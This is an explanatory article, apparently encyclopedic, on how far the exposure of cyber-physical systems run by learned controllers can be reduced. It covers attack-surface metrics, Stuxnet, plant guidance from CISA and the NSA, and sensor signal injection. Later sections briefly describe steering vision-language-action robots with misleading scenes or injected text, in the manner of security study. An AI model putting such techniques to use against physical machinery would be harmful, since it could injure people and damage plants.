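# Security of cyber-physical systems controlled by learned models: can exposure be minimised?

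## How a learned controller is connected to the world, and what exposure means

In a cyber-physical system, computers read sensors and drive actuators to control a physical process. Examples include power grids, waterworks, cars, pacemakers and factory robots. Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term in 2006, according to *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Cardenas, 2021). Automatic control goes back at least to the steam governor of 1788, a mechanical device that held an engine's speed steady.

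Traditionally, people worked out by hand the rule that turns a measurement into a movement. In a growing number of machines, training now produces part of that rule. A learned controller is one whose decisions come wholly or partly from a trained model rather than from hand-written rules.

A standard way to secure a computer system against strangers is to remove their points of access, for example by closing network ports, uninstalling unused services or unplugging cables. This is harder to apply to a controller, because it needs information from its surroundings, and some of that information comes from places that anyone can touch, light up or stand in front of. How much exposure can be removed depends on how the controller is connected to the world.

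### The control loop

For example, a learned controller might adjust the inlet valve of a water tank to hold the level at 3 m. The tank has a floor area of 10 square metres and overflows when the water is 4 m deep. Water flows out at a constant 0.02 cubic metres a second, and the valve can let in between 0 and 0.05 cubic metres a second.

A sensor turns the water level into an electrical signal. The controller compares the reading with the target of 3 m and computes a new valve opening. An actuator, here the motor on the valve, carries out the command. This changes the flow into the tank and therefore the level, which the sensor then measures again. A supervisory computer is usually connected to this loop so that an operator can watch the level or change the target.

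The physics fits in one line. If *h* is the level, *A* the floor area, and *q* the flow in or out, then

d*h*/d*t* = (*q*_in − *q*_out) / *A*.

With the inlet at 0.02, the two flows cancel and the level stays constant. With the valve fully open, the level rises by (0.05 − 0.02)/10 = 0.003 m (3 mm) per second, so the water takes 333 seconds, about five and a half minutes, to rise the metre from the target to the rim. With the valve shut, the level falls by 2 mm per second and the tank is empty after 25 minutes. No controller, compromised or not, can change the level faster than these rates. The controller receives only a reading of the level, and everything it does to the water depends on that reading.

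### The layers of an industrial site

On a real site, the tank's control loop would be one of hundreds. Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort the equipment into levels, from the machinery up to the offices. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies use these levels in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) to show where trained models are or could be used. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control industrial equipment.

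| Level | Typical equipment | Uses of learned models, after CISA |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the rugged computers that run a machine's control logic | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room systems and operators' screens | Early warning of equipment trouble |
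| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management, archives of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company-wide IT | Language models and software agents for workflows, analysis of exported plant data |

The tank's sensor and valve belong to level 0 and its controller to level 1. The operator's screen is at level 2.

Cardenas describes how plant owners first isolated the control computers at the lower levels from the internet and from their own corporate networks, then reconnected them for efficiency. The serial protocols of the 1970s to 1990s gained internet-compatible versions around 2000. Firewalls and data diodes (devices that pass data in only one direction) now provide some of the protection that isolation once did. CISA notes that some OT devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to function.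 Such a connection gives a machine near the bottom of the table a link to the outside that bypasses the levels above it.

### Where learned controllers work today

Most entries in the table describe models that predict or advise. If a maintenance forecast is wrong, the error affects the machinery only when a person acts on it. Models that control machinery directly are less common.

Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced in October that several of its AI agents were running acid gas removal at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents learned on a simulator of the plant by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a reward. Yokogawa then evaluated their reliability and validity, connected them to its existing production control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied, and extended their control in three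 phases until it covered the core of the process. The company reports initial savings of 10 to 15% in steam and in amine, the solvent that absorbs the acid gases, and about 5% in power. These figures come from its own evaluation, which was still under way. Yokogawa does not report testing the agents against deliberate interference.

Robots have gone further, with the model often handling the whole path from camera to motor. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a language instruction directly into robot movements. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model-driven robot works as a loop. The task, the robot's memory and its observations become a description of the world, then a line of reasoning, a plan and an action. The action changes the robot and its surroundings, which affects the next observation.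 In an end-to-end VLA, the description, reasoning and plan may never appear as separate data, so an engineer may be unable to check the plan before the arm moves.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest VLA in November 2026. A report in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság, *Már a kecskeméti Mercedes-gyárban is munkába álltak az ember alakú robotok* (2026), describes its trial, still a pilot, in two working Mercedes-Benz plants, at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. Humanoid robots from the American firm Apptronik picked loose metal parts out of containers and arranged them in the order the cars on the line needed them. The robots corrected their movements when a grasp went wrong, and succeeded 96% of the time.

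According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays reporting by Ars Technica, the model runs on cloud servers, and this adds some delay. The control loop of a robot that depends on a distant server includes the whole network connection to a data centre, whereas the tank's sensor and controller are joined by a few metres of cable.

Another carmaker, BMW, says that Figure 02, a humanoid from Figure AI, moved more than 90,000 sheet metal parts in about 1,250 operating hours during 2025 at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Early that year Figure's chief executive wrote of a fleet at work, but a BMW spokesman told Fortune (2025) that only one robot was operating at any given time, outside production hours. BMW's later total amounts to 125 ten-hour shifts, or roughly six months of weekdays, so regular work on the line probably came after a long trial.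 The successor robot uses a VLA named Helix 02, and Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* presents its work in the plant's logistics hall as a first demonstration.

The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. The count covers all humanoids, whatever software controls them.

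### Attack surface, exposure and threat model

The standard definition of an *attack surface*, from the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the "set of points on the boundary of a system", one of its components or an environment where an attacker "can try to enter, cause an effect on ..." it. For machinery, the important part is "cause an effect on", because a person who warms a thermometer with a hand affects the system without entering it.

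Cardenas marks eight such points on the control loop. At the tank they are the level sensor, the line from the sensor to the controller, the controller, the line from the controller to the valve, the valve's motor, the tank itself, the line to the supervisory computer, and that computer. Training adds more points. Liu and colleagues count twelve surfaces for robots that run on large trained models, starting with the supply chain for the model and its data. Their definition is narrower than NIST's because they count only the earliest boundary where an attacker can make a piece of information untrustworthy. If someone falsifies a camera image and a motor turns the wrong way as a result, then by that definition the camera is the surface and the motor's movement is an effect of the attack.

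An entry point is a part of a system that takes in data from outside, such as a sensor. Entry points make up much of an attack surface but not all of it. For example, someone can drill through the tank's wall, which takes in no data.

Exposure is how much of the attack surface a given attacker can reach, weighted by the harm each point allows. As a rough formula, for an attacker *a* and points numbered *i*,

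exposure(*a*) = Σ *r*ᵢ(*a*) × *h*ᵢ,

where *r* runs from 0 (out of reach) to 1 (reachable at will) and *h* is the harm that control of the point makes possible. The sum is crude. It counts the same flood twice if two points lead to it, and it misses harms that need two points at once. But it separates two things that a bare count of connections confuses. Suppose that the tank's supervisory computer accepts logins from the internet and that the level sensor sits behind a locked door. Control of either one is enough to cause an overflow. For a stranger abroad, the login accounts for nearly all the exposure, and closing it brings the sum close to zero. For a maintenance technician with a key to the door, closing the login changes very little.

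So exposure is defined only relative to a threat model, which is a description of the attackers a designer has in mind, including what they can reach, what they know and what they want. Adding the technician to the tank's threat model raises the tank's exposure even though its wiring stays the same.

### Security failures and safety failures

Suppose dirt fouls the tank's level sensor and the reading sticks at 2.5 m. The controller opens the valve to add the missing half metre, but the reading does not change, so the valve stays open and the tank overflows about five and a half minutes later. An intruder could cause the same overflow by replacing the true reading with a constant 2.5 m. That would be a security failure rather than a safety failure, because someone intended it.

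CISA and its partner agencies distinguish safety from security by what is protected, not by intent. In their guidance, "safety" means the physical safety of people and property, and "security" means properties of information and information systems, such as confidentiality, integrity and availability. In a cyber-physical system, a loss of security can lead to a loss of safety within minutes.

Protections against accidental failures differ from protections against attacks, even when the results are the same, because of how safety engineers reason about likelihood. Under IEC 61508, the general safety standard for control systems, engineers list the hazards, estimate how probable and how serious each failure is, and design the system to meet its requirements with all of those causes taken into account. Cardenas objects that the resulting protections are generally designed for independent, non-malicious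 failures. Power grids, for instance, follow a rule that the loss of any one component must leave the rest running. This depends on the protective equipment reacting as its engineers configured it, but an attacker can change the configuration first. An attacker can also wait for the worst moment to cause a failure, whereas dirt on a sensor would cause one then only by chance.

It may be hard to tell afterwards whether an attacker caused a failure, and learned controllers probably make it harder. A robot that succeeds 96% of the time fails one attempt in 25 even without an attack. If an attacker caused a few more failures of the same sort, they might look like chance variation in the log.

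### Why ordinary remedies fit badly

Much of an office computer's security comes from installing updates, restarting the machine, replacing it after a few years and restoring a backup after a serious failure. Each of these steps is difficult in a plant.

Cardenas writes that most industrial control equipment lasts at least 25 years and that owners seldom replace it before they have written off its full cost. Some of these devices date from a time when everything on the same network could be trusted. After researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library, the major manufacturers issued patches, but Cardenas expects that most embedded devices that monitor or control physical equipment will never receive one. Owners can put a box on the network cable in front of an old device to encrypt and authenticate its traffic, but this doesn't help once an attacker controls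 the device itself.

Updates also carry risks. Cardenas mentions a power plant that shut down because one computer rebooted after a patch, and adds that changing the software can void a device's safety certification. A process that runs day and night can also rarely stop for a restart. Learned models add to the problem because they need updating more often than the machinery around them. CISA warns that a model can lose accuracy when the production process changes, and advises operators to update and validate their models regularly.

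Controllers may also have little time for security checks. A trusted device can detect tampering by verifying the contents of a controller's memory, but in the designs that Cardenas reviews, the measurement takes five to seven seconds and must run without interruption. The tank could tolerate that delay, since its level rises by at most 21 mm in seven seconds. A robot arm in mid-swing, or a relay that protects a power line, may have only milliseconds to respond. CISA gives no single limit on delay because requirements vary so much between sectors, but it notes that delay matters more when the model takes an active part in control.

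Some physical harm, such as a crushed hand or a poisoned river, can't be undone the way lost files can be restored from a backup. A defence that detects an attack and cleans up afterwards is often good enough in an office, but it can come too late in a plant.

### Four positions on exposure

People who work on these systems take four approaches to securing them. Some would remove entry points, because an attacker cannot use a port, service or sensor that is no longer there. Others hold that the physical world is itself an entry point, since a sensor responds to whatever sound, light or radio signal reaches it, and that designers have to accept this and defend the readings. A third group assumes that someone will eventually compromise the controller and tries to limit what it can do after that, for example with interlocks that act independently of it. A fourth group wants mathematical proof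 that the system keeps certain properties for every input within stated bounds.

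## The case for removing entry points

Engineers can list a machine's open ports, running services, user accounts and cables, and remove the ones it doesn't need, without knowing what flaws they contain. Removing a service protects against every flaw in it, including those nobody has found yet, whereas a patch closes one flaw after someone has discovered it. This matters more in a plant than in an office, because many industrial devices stay in use for decades and never receive a patch.

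The Sasser worm of 2004 spread through a flaw in a Windows interface that takes requests from other computers. Anyone on the network could reach that interface in Windows 2000 and Windows XP, but in Windows Server 2003 Microsoft had restricted it to local administrators to reduce the attack surface. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) report in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* that the worm did not affect Server 2003, and that a similar restriction on another interface protected Windows XP and Server 2003 from the Zotob worm. The restrictions would have worked whether or not Microsoft knew about the flaws.

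Suppose that each entry point independently has a 2% chance of hiding a flaw an attacker can use. The chance that at least one of *n* entry points has such a flaw is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 64% for 50 entry points and just under 10% for five. The 2% is invented, and real flaws are not independent because services often share code. Removing entry points still lowers the chance whatever the true figure is, unless one of the remaining points is certain to have a usable flaw, in which case the chance stays at 100%.

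### Counting opportunities instead of bugs

Michael Howard, a security engineer at Microsoft, introduced the term "attack surface" to software security in 2003. Later that year, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing turned it into a way of comparing versions of the same system. They objected to existing measures because counting known bugs misses undiscovered ones and gives trivial bugs the same weight as dangerous ones, while counting published security warnings ignores how the owner has set up a particular machine.

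They instead counted opportunities for attack, using a list of 20 kinds of Windows feature that attackers had often used, such as open network sockets, guest accounts and files that anyone could change. Each instance of a listed feature added a weight to the score. An open socket added 1.0. An installed service added 0.4, plus another 0.8 if it started by default and another 0.9 if it ran with administrator rights.

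Windows NT 4.0 with its web server installed scored 598.3. Applying Microsoft's security checklist, which involves disabling services, deleting unneeded accounts and tightening file permissions, lowered the score to 395.4. For Windows 2000, the checklist lowered the score from 342.2 to 305.1. Machines set up according to the checklists escaped the Code Red worm, which attacked the web server. Windows 2000 came with that server switched on, and many people whose machines were infected by Code Red or the later Nimda worm did not know they were running it.

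The list and its weights depended on Howard's knowledge of past attacks on Windows, which made the method hard to apply to other systems. When Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing tried it on Linux, they found 14 kinds of feature but had no basis for weighting them, so they used unweighted counts. They then looked for a method that needed no history of attacks.

### How the metric works

An attacker has to send data into a program or get data out of it. *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, 2007) defines a metric that covers three kinds of resource that make this possible.

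- *Methods* are the functions in the program's code that receive data from outside (entry points) or send data out (exit points).
- *Channels* are the means of connecting to the program, such as network sockets.
- *Untrusted data items* are files, database records and other stored data that both the program and the attacker can use. An attacker can change a file today and leave the program to read it tomorrow, without ever connecting to it.

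Each resource gets a weight equal to its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. For a method, damage potential depends on its privilege, meaning how much of the computer the method may control, because an attacker who takes over a function acquires its privilege. For a channel it depends on the protocol, and for a data item on the type. Effort in all three cases depends on access rights, for example whether the attacker must first log in. If *d* is damage potential and *e* is effort, the measurement is three sums, over the methods *m*, the channels *c* and the data items *i*:

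⟨ Σ *d*(*m*)/*e*(*m*), Σ *d*(*c*)/*e*(*c*), Σ *d*(*i*)/*e*(*i*) ⟩.

Manadhata and his co-authors keep the sums separate because files and sockets have no common unit. The formula resembles the earlier one for exposure, with 1/*e* in place of reachability. But exposure depends on a particular attacker, and they deliberately make no assumptions about the attacker's identity or abilities.

The formal paper also proves a theorem that supports removal. If system A has every method, channel and data item that system B has, and at least one more, then, all else being equal, the potential attacks on A include all those on B and some others. This is because any sequence of operations that can happen on B can also happen on A, and A allows at least one further sequence that uses the added resource. However, the paper defines a "potential attack" as any sequence that contains an input or an output,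 which includes ordinary use. The theorem therefore shows that A offers more opportunities for attack, but not how many of them would succeed.

To get from opportunities to risk, one would multiply each weight by the probability that the resource has an exploitable flaw. Manadhata and colleagues consider this probability too hard to estimate and set it to 1 everywhere, which assumes that every function has an exploitable flaw, whether or not anyone has found it. This assumption is pessimistic, but natural for someone who wants protection from flaws that nobody can list.

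### Two file servers compared

The 2007 measurement report applies the method to ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, two programs that let users transfer files to and from a Linux computer. ProFTPD has about 28,000 lines of code and Wu-FTPD about 26,000. The researchers searched the code for functions that call standard input and output routines, and watched the running programs to find their channels and files.

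They then assigned the numbers by judgement. A function that runs as root, with full control of the computer, has a damage potential of 5. One that runs under ProFTPD's own account has 4, and one with an ordinary user's rights has 3. The effort is 5 if the attacker needs root access, 3 if a login is enough, and 1 if no personal login is needed. The table gives the sums for methods, calculated from the published counts and weights.

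| Server | Privilege of the function | Access the attacker needs | Entry and exit points | Weight of each | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD | Root (5) | Root (5) | 16 | 1.00 | 16.00 |
| ProFTPD | Root (5) | Login (3) | 25 | 1.67 | 41.67 |
| ProFTPD | Root (5) | None (1) | 27 | 5.00 | 135.00 |
| ProFTPD | Special account (4) | Login (3) | 10 | 1.33 | 13.33 |
| ProFTPD | Special account (4) | None or anonymous (1) | 29 | 4.00 | 116.00 |
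| **ProFTPD, total** | | | **107** | | **322.00** |
| Wu-FTPD | Root (5) | Login (3) | 11 | 1.67 | 18.33 |
| Wu-FTPD | Root (5) | None (1) | 39 | 5.00 | 195.00 |
| Wu-FTPD | User (3) | Login (3) | 14 | 1.00 | 14.00 |
| Wu-FTPD | User (3) | Anonymous or guest (1) | 55 | 3.00 | 165.00 |
| **Wu-FTPD, total** | | | **119** | | **392.33** |

The published total for ProFTPD is 312.99, not 322.00. This is probably a slip, because the same counts reproduce the researchers' other published figures, which use different weights. The ranking is the same either way.

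Each server opens one network channel that anyone can reach, so both score 1.00 on channels. Every file has a damage potential of 1. ProFTPD has 12 files that need root access (effort 5), 18 that need its special account (effort 4) and 12 open to everyone (effort 1), which gives 12/5 + 18/4 + 12/1 = 18.90. The same calculation for Wu-FTPD is 23/5 + 12/3 + 9/1 = 17.60.

ProFTPD does better on methods, Wu-FTPD does slightly better on data, and they tie on channels, so neither is better overall. The researchers advise an administrator to choose ProFTPD if the main concern is an intruder taking over the computer, and Wu-FTPD if it is the safety of the stored files.

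The breakdown may be more useful than the totals. In ProFTPD, 27 entry and exit points run as root before the user has logged in, and they contribute 135 to the total of 322. Moving them behind the login would reduce their contribution to 45. Developers could decide to make this change without first finding a bug.

The choice of weights can reverse the ranking, though. Manadhata and colleagues varied the gap between neighbouring levels of privilege and of access from 1 to 20. With a gap of 2 for privilege and 17 for access, ProFTPD scores 349.7 on methods and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With gaps of 17 and 6, ProFTPD scores 1,785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1,672.1, so ProFTPD ranks worse. Almost no choice of gaps changed the order of two mail servers they compared, because one had far more entry and exit points than the other. They advise choosing a medium gap for privilege and a medium or large one for access, so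 that both influence the result. This makes the comparison more balanced, but nobody knows how much more damage an attacker does with root privilege than without it.

### What the researchers validated

In one of two tests of their method, the researchers surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators. Of these, 95% agreed that methods and channels belong in the measurement, and 85% agreed that data does. 70% agreed that the ratio of damage to effort indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource, while 20% disagreed. Answers about channel protocols and data types were inconclusive. Some administrators said that a network socket is only as dangerous as the function that handles its input.

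The researchers also studied 110 Microsoft security bulletins from 2004 to 2006, which yielded 202 observations. All of them mentioned a method, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. Microsoft's severity rating tended to rise with the privilege of the vulnerable function and fall with the access rights an attacker needed. This is limited support, because Microsoft bases its ratings on how much harm a flaw can do and how hard it is to exploit. The analysis therefore mostly shows that two groups of experts judge flaws by similar criteria.

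Neither test checks whether attackers break into the higher-scoring system more often. The researchers acknowledge that they did not validate specific results, such as the comparison of file servers, and they left the comparison with real attacks for later work. They offer anecdotal evidence instead, citing the two worms and the fact that ProFTPD's developers, many of whom had worked on Wu-FTPD, set out to write a more secure replacement.

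### Closing entry points in a plant

The owner of the water tank could apply the same reasoning without computing any sums. Plant engineers mainly remove entry points by dividing the network, making links one-way, closing remote access and disabling unused functions.

Network segmentation divides a site into zones of equipment with similar protection needs and joins them only through controlled links called conduits. The tank's controller and supervisory computer might form one zone, with a firewall that lets readings through to the site's archive and blocks nearly everything else. Someone who breaks into an office computer then can't send commands straight to the valve. But an intruder who gets into the zone often faces few further checks. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Guides OT Operators to Ease Security Costs, Complexity*, CISA warned in February 2026 that many owners still use industrial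 protocols without basic authentication or integrity checks, which lets an intruder impersonate a device or alter a message sent to one. Secure versions of these protocols have existed for more than two decades, but owners have been slow to adopt them, partly because of cost, complexity and worries about delay.

A data diode is a one-way link. It typically has a light source on the plant's side and only a light detector on the other, so readings can leave but no signal can return, even if the software has flaws. This protection depends on physics rather than on a correct firewall configuration. The diode doesn't stop false readings from passing through, and it also blocks legitimate incoming traffic, such as a new target level for the tank or an update to its controller.

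Closing remote access stops a stranger with a stolen password from logging in to the plant from outside. But the equipment still needs maintenance, so a technician comes in person and plugs in a laptop that was on another network the day before. Many owners also depend on suppliers who work remotely. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure* describes a December 2026 industry event at which Walid Dimachkie of the security firm Appgate urged agencies to assume that contractors' devices are already compromised. He recommended routing contractors' sessions through an intermediary, recording them and being able to cut them off at once. He also advised first searching for remote connections that the security team doesn't know about. Several speakers, including Dimachkie, came from companies that sell access controls, but the advice to search for unknown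 connections is sound regardless.

Disabling unused functions is the easiest of these measures, but the benefit can fade. Howard and colleagues point out that an owner who switches features back on over the years can end up with a system as insecure as one that shipped with everything enabled. Some functions also have to stay enabled. The tank's controller, for example, must read its level sensor, move its valve and accept a new control program when the process changes.

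Plant owners keep adding connections for remote monitoring, live analysis and maintenance forecasts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Agencies Release New Guidance to Secure Industrial Networks* reports that the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre responded to this trend by leading international work on a set of principles, published in January 2026. The principles are meant to reduce exposure during network design, before anyone connects the equipment.

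### How Stuxnet crossed an air gap

An air gap is the strictest form of segmentation, with no cable or radio link between the plant's network and any other. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz relied on an air gap, but the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, crossed it.

The worm could spread on USB drives and in the project files where engineers keep control programs for Siemens PLCs, so a contractor could bring it into the plant on a drive or a maintenance laptop. The security firm Symantec traced the infections it had records of to five organisations in Iran. Kaspersky, another security firm, later identified these as companies that worked mostly in industrial automation.

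Once Stuxnet reached the right PLCs, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators readings recorded during normal running. An attack like this, which changes the physical state but keeps the readings consistent with normal operation, is called a *stealthy attack*. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

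In terms of the metric, an air gap removes the channels that an outsider could use but leaves the untrusted data items. An attacker can change a project file or the contents of a USB drive, and a plant computer can read them later. The owner can make this route harder to use by scanning every drive, locking the USB ports or keeping a laptop that never leaves the site, but none of these measures closes it completely as long as the PLCs need new programs.

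The air gap at Natanz probably made the attack much harder. Stuxnet's makers used four previously unknown Windows flaws and digital certificates stolen from two companies, and few attackers had the resources to do this. Such attacks may be getting easier. In October 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are using AI to develop exploits faster, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

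### What governments advise for AI in plants

A new learned model adds entry points to a plant, because it needs data, computing equipment and often a connection to its supplier. In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to ask whether they need a model before they install it. The agencies also advise them to check whether an established technology would meet the need, and to count the larger attack surface as a drawback of the model.

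In their fictional example, a model should predict a generator's failure 30 days ahead. Before buying it, the owner writes down targets, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and things the model must not do, such as push the network above 80% of its capacity. An owner who finds that a simpler method meets the targets does not install the model, and so does not create its entry points.

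The agencies recommend that owners who do go ahead push data out of the plant's network to the model, so that the model has no persistent access to the network. Where data must reach the business network, they suggest one-way transfers and audited storage in between. They also advise owners to ask suppliers whether a product can run on site without a constant internet connection, and under what conditions the operator can switch off its AI features. This design still carries a risk, because a central collection of operating data could help an attacker plan a more precise attack on the machinery. The data therefore need protection after they leave the plant.

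The agencies want owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If a model changes the control logic itself, they suggest using thresholds or independent sensor readings to trigger human intervention. They are firmest about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, because such models may not be reliable enough and can invent plausible but false information.

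This advice, which is voluntary, suits a model that forecasts or recommends. The generator model only needs to read data, which can flow out through a diode while a technician decides what to repair. The advice fits less well when the model is the controller. The agents that Yokogawa connected at the Fadhili gas plant have to send commands to the process, so if the plant had only a one-way link out, they would have to run inside it. A robot whose model runs in a distant data centre has to send images out and receive movement commands back, and having a person approve every movement would defeat the purpose of most robots. In these cases an owner can follow the advice by moving the model on site, but the path from model to machinery has to stay open.

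Later US guidance focuses more on what happens when an entry point stays open. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published jointly with four other parts of the US government, applies *zero trust* to plants. Defenders assume that an intruder may already be inside the network, so they keep verifying users, devices and communications even inside it. The guidance still includes segmentation. Virtualization Review's *Federal Zero Trust Guide Puts OT Security Under IT Scrutiny* (2026) lists zones and conduits among the guidance's main subjects, along with a full inventory of equipment, secure supply chains and control over who may log in.

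On 8 October the NSA followed with its own zero-trust guidance, written mainly for military and national security systems. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that the agency warns that old or specialised equipment may not support the security controls used in office systems. The NSA also lists AI among the sources of new attack surfaces in plants. Together, the two documents suggest that US agencies still want owners to close entry points but no longer expect this to keep every intruder out.

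### A legal duty to limit attack surfaces

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require manufacturers to design products to limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces, and to deliver them with secure default settings. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including many industrial controllers and robots, but excludes some products that have their own rules, such as cars and medical devices.

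The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Under the adopted text, manufacturers have to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents from 11 September 2026. The design requirements, including the one on attack surfaces, apply from 11 December 2027. A product already on the market before that date has to meet them only if the manufacturer substantially modifies it afterwards. Since plant equipment often runs for 25 years or more, machines exempt from these requirements could remain in use until the 2050s.

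The Act requires manufacturers to base a product's design on an assessment of its risks but does not prescribe a metric. The scope of "external interfaces" is also unclear. The Act defines a physical connection as one between electronic systems or their components, which fits a network socket or a USB port. This definition is harder to apply to the view from a robot's camera, because most things in front of the lens are not electronic systems.

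### The metric applied to a camera

Suppose a robot sorts parcels using one camera, a VLA and an arm. One function in its software reads images from the camera. This function runs with an ordinary user's rights (3), and showing the camera something requires no login (1), so it contributes 3/1 = 3 under the scheme used for the file servers. The robot also has 60 functions for remote maintenance, which run as root (5) and require a login (3). Each contributes 5/3, so together they contribute 100. The sum for methods is 103, and removing remote maintenance reduces it to 3.

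This apparent reduction of 97% may well be accurate for an attacker on the internet, but a person who can place an object in front of the camera has the same influence on the arm as before. The camera's reading function counts as one entry point however many scenes could steer the robot, just as a network function counts as one however many messages it accepts. Developers can often write a strict check that rejects most malformed network messages, but it is much harder to write a rule that rejects misleading scenes and accepts all the ordinary ones.

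If a simple barcode reader replaced the VLA and used the same camera and reading function, the camera would still contribute 3. The formal model also includes *indirect* entry points, which are functions that receive outside data from other functions, so a larger program might score a little higher. However, what the VLA has learned lies mainly in its numerical parameters, not in its functions. The metric would count the parameter file as a data item if an attacker could alter it, but it has no term for how the model responds to camera images.

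Damage potential and effort, the two parts of the ratio, are also poor measures for a camera. Damage potential depends on the privilege an attacker gains on the computer, but someone who misleads the robot with an object gains none. The harm comes from an arm following the software's commands. Effort depends on access rights, and a camera doesn't check any, so the metric would assign an effort of 1 even though misleading a particular robot might take anywhere from a minute to months of preparation.

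Manadhata and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Their method covers only attacks that send data into a system or receive data from it. It excludes side channels, through which an attacker learns something from a by-product such as a device's power use or response time. A related gap is physical interference with a sensor, for instance by sound or light, which may use a route missing from the list of channels. The method also compares systems in the same environment. If the owner moves the parcel robot from a fenced hall to a public shop, its score stays the same because its software has not changed, even though many more people can now reach the camera.

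In the formal paper, Manadhata and colleagues imagine one system with 1,000 entry points, each with a weight of 1, and another with a single entry point with a weight of 999. The first has the larger attack surface, but intuitively it is more secure. The researchers don't expect such cases in practice, because they compare only similar systems with comparable weights. However, if an analyst weighted the camera by the physical harm it allows, the parcel robot without its remote maintenance might look a lot like the second system.

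Some of the difficulty comes from the term "attack surface", which has no single agreed definition. In *Attack Surface Definitions*, Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues (2018) reviewed 644 works that use the term and found that 71% neither define it nor cite a definition. The others contain 48 definitions, and the reviewers sorted those that other works had cited into six themes. One theme covers methods, channels and data, and under it the camera counts as a single function. Another covers all the ways in which an attacker could cause damage, so each misleading scene might count separately. A third covers only reachable vulnerabilities, so a system without flaws has no attack surface. The reviewers treat the definition by Howard, Pincus and Wing as canonical, but they recommend that people choose a definition that suits their field and state which one they mean.

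Defenders of the metric can reply that its creators meant it only as a relative measure. Howard and colleagues wanted to say that one version of a system is more secure than another with respect to a fixed list of features, not that a system is secure. They called it a big mistake to compare the scores of Windows and Linux, since the features and the threats differ. Manadhata and his co-authors likewise offered their metric as one among several. Neither group claimed that a low score would mean the parcel robot is safe, so the camera doesn't refute them.

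This reply is correct for some comparisons. If two parcel robots have the same camera and model, but one also runs a web server that nobody uses, the metric ranks them correctly and the owner should switch the server off. But the reply leaves out the comparison that matters most for learned controllers. An owner choosing between the barcode reader and the VLA gets almost the same score for both, although the VLA may react to anything in view and the barcode reader only to barcodes.

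Supporters of removal can still propose narrowing the sensor itself, which doesn't depend on the metric. A parcel robot that only needs an address code could use a scanner under a closed hood, which would block its view of the rest of the room. The owner could also fence off the area in view, although parcels would still come in from outside and could carry a misleading image past the fence, as a USB drive carries a file across an air gap. How far the owner can restrict the input depends on the task. The water tank needs only a single number from its surroundings, but a humanoid that picks loose metal parts out of a container has to see whatever is in the container, so its owner cannot remove that entry point without giving up the job.

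## The case that physical signals are entry points

Researchers who study sensor security would count even the water tank's level sensor as an entry point, although it supplies only one number and sits behind a locked door. The sensor derives that number from a voltage. Sound, light or radio waves can sometimes change the voltage without changing the water level, and an attacker who does this can steer the controller without using the network.

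*Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (Yu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) places sensors on the border between a system and its surroundings, whereas actuators take no input directly from the physical world. Passwords and encryption don't protect this border. Out-of-band signal injection attacks target the conversion of a physical quantity into an analogue property such as a voltage. According to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019), this conversion "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". A digital signature can prove that a reading came unaltered from a particular sensor. But the sensor can only sign a reading after the conversion, so a reading that was already false gets a valid signature.

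An *out-of-band signal* is sound, light, radio or another physical signal that changes a sensor's reading by a route its designers did not intend. Warming a thermometer with a hairdryer doesn't count, because the reading is correct for the air around the thermometer. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Yan, Shin and colleagues, 2020) excludes such cases because a better sensor would not prevent them. Liu and colleagues similarly separate two attack surfaces for robots. One covers text that a robot reads correctly but wrongly obeys, and the other covers light or sound that corrupts the raw signal.

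### From the water to the number

There are more than 370 types of sensor, but most share the same few parts. Suppose the tank's level sensor is a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank. A measurement then passes through four stages.

1. A *transducer* turns the water pressure into a small voltage, here 10 millivolts (mV) for each metre of water.
2. An *amplifier* multiplies this voltage by 100, so each metre gives 1 volt.
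3. A *filter* removes fluctuations that are too fast to be real changes in the water level.
4. A *digitiser*, or analogue-to-digital converter, measures the voltage at regular intervals and passes the result on as a number.

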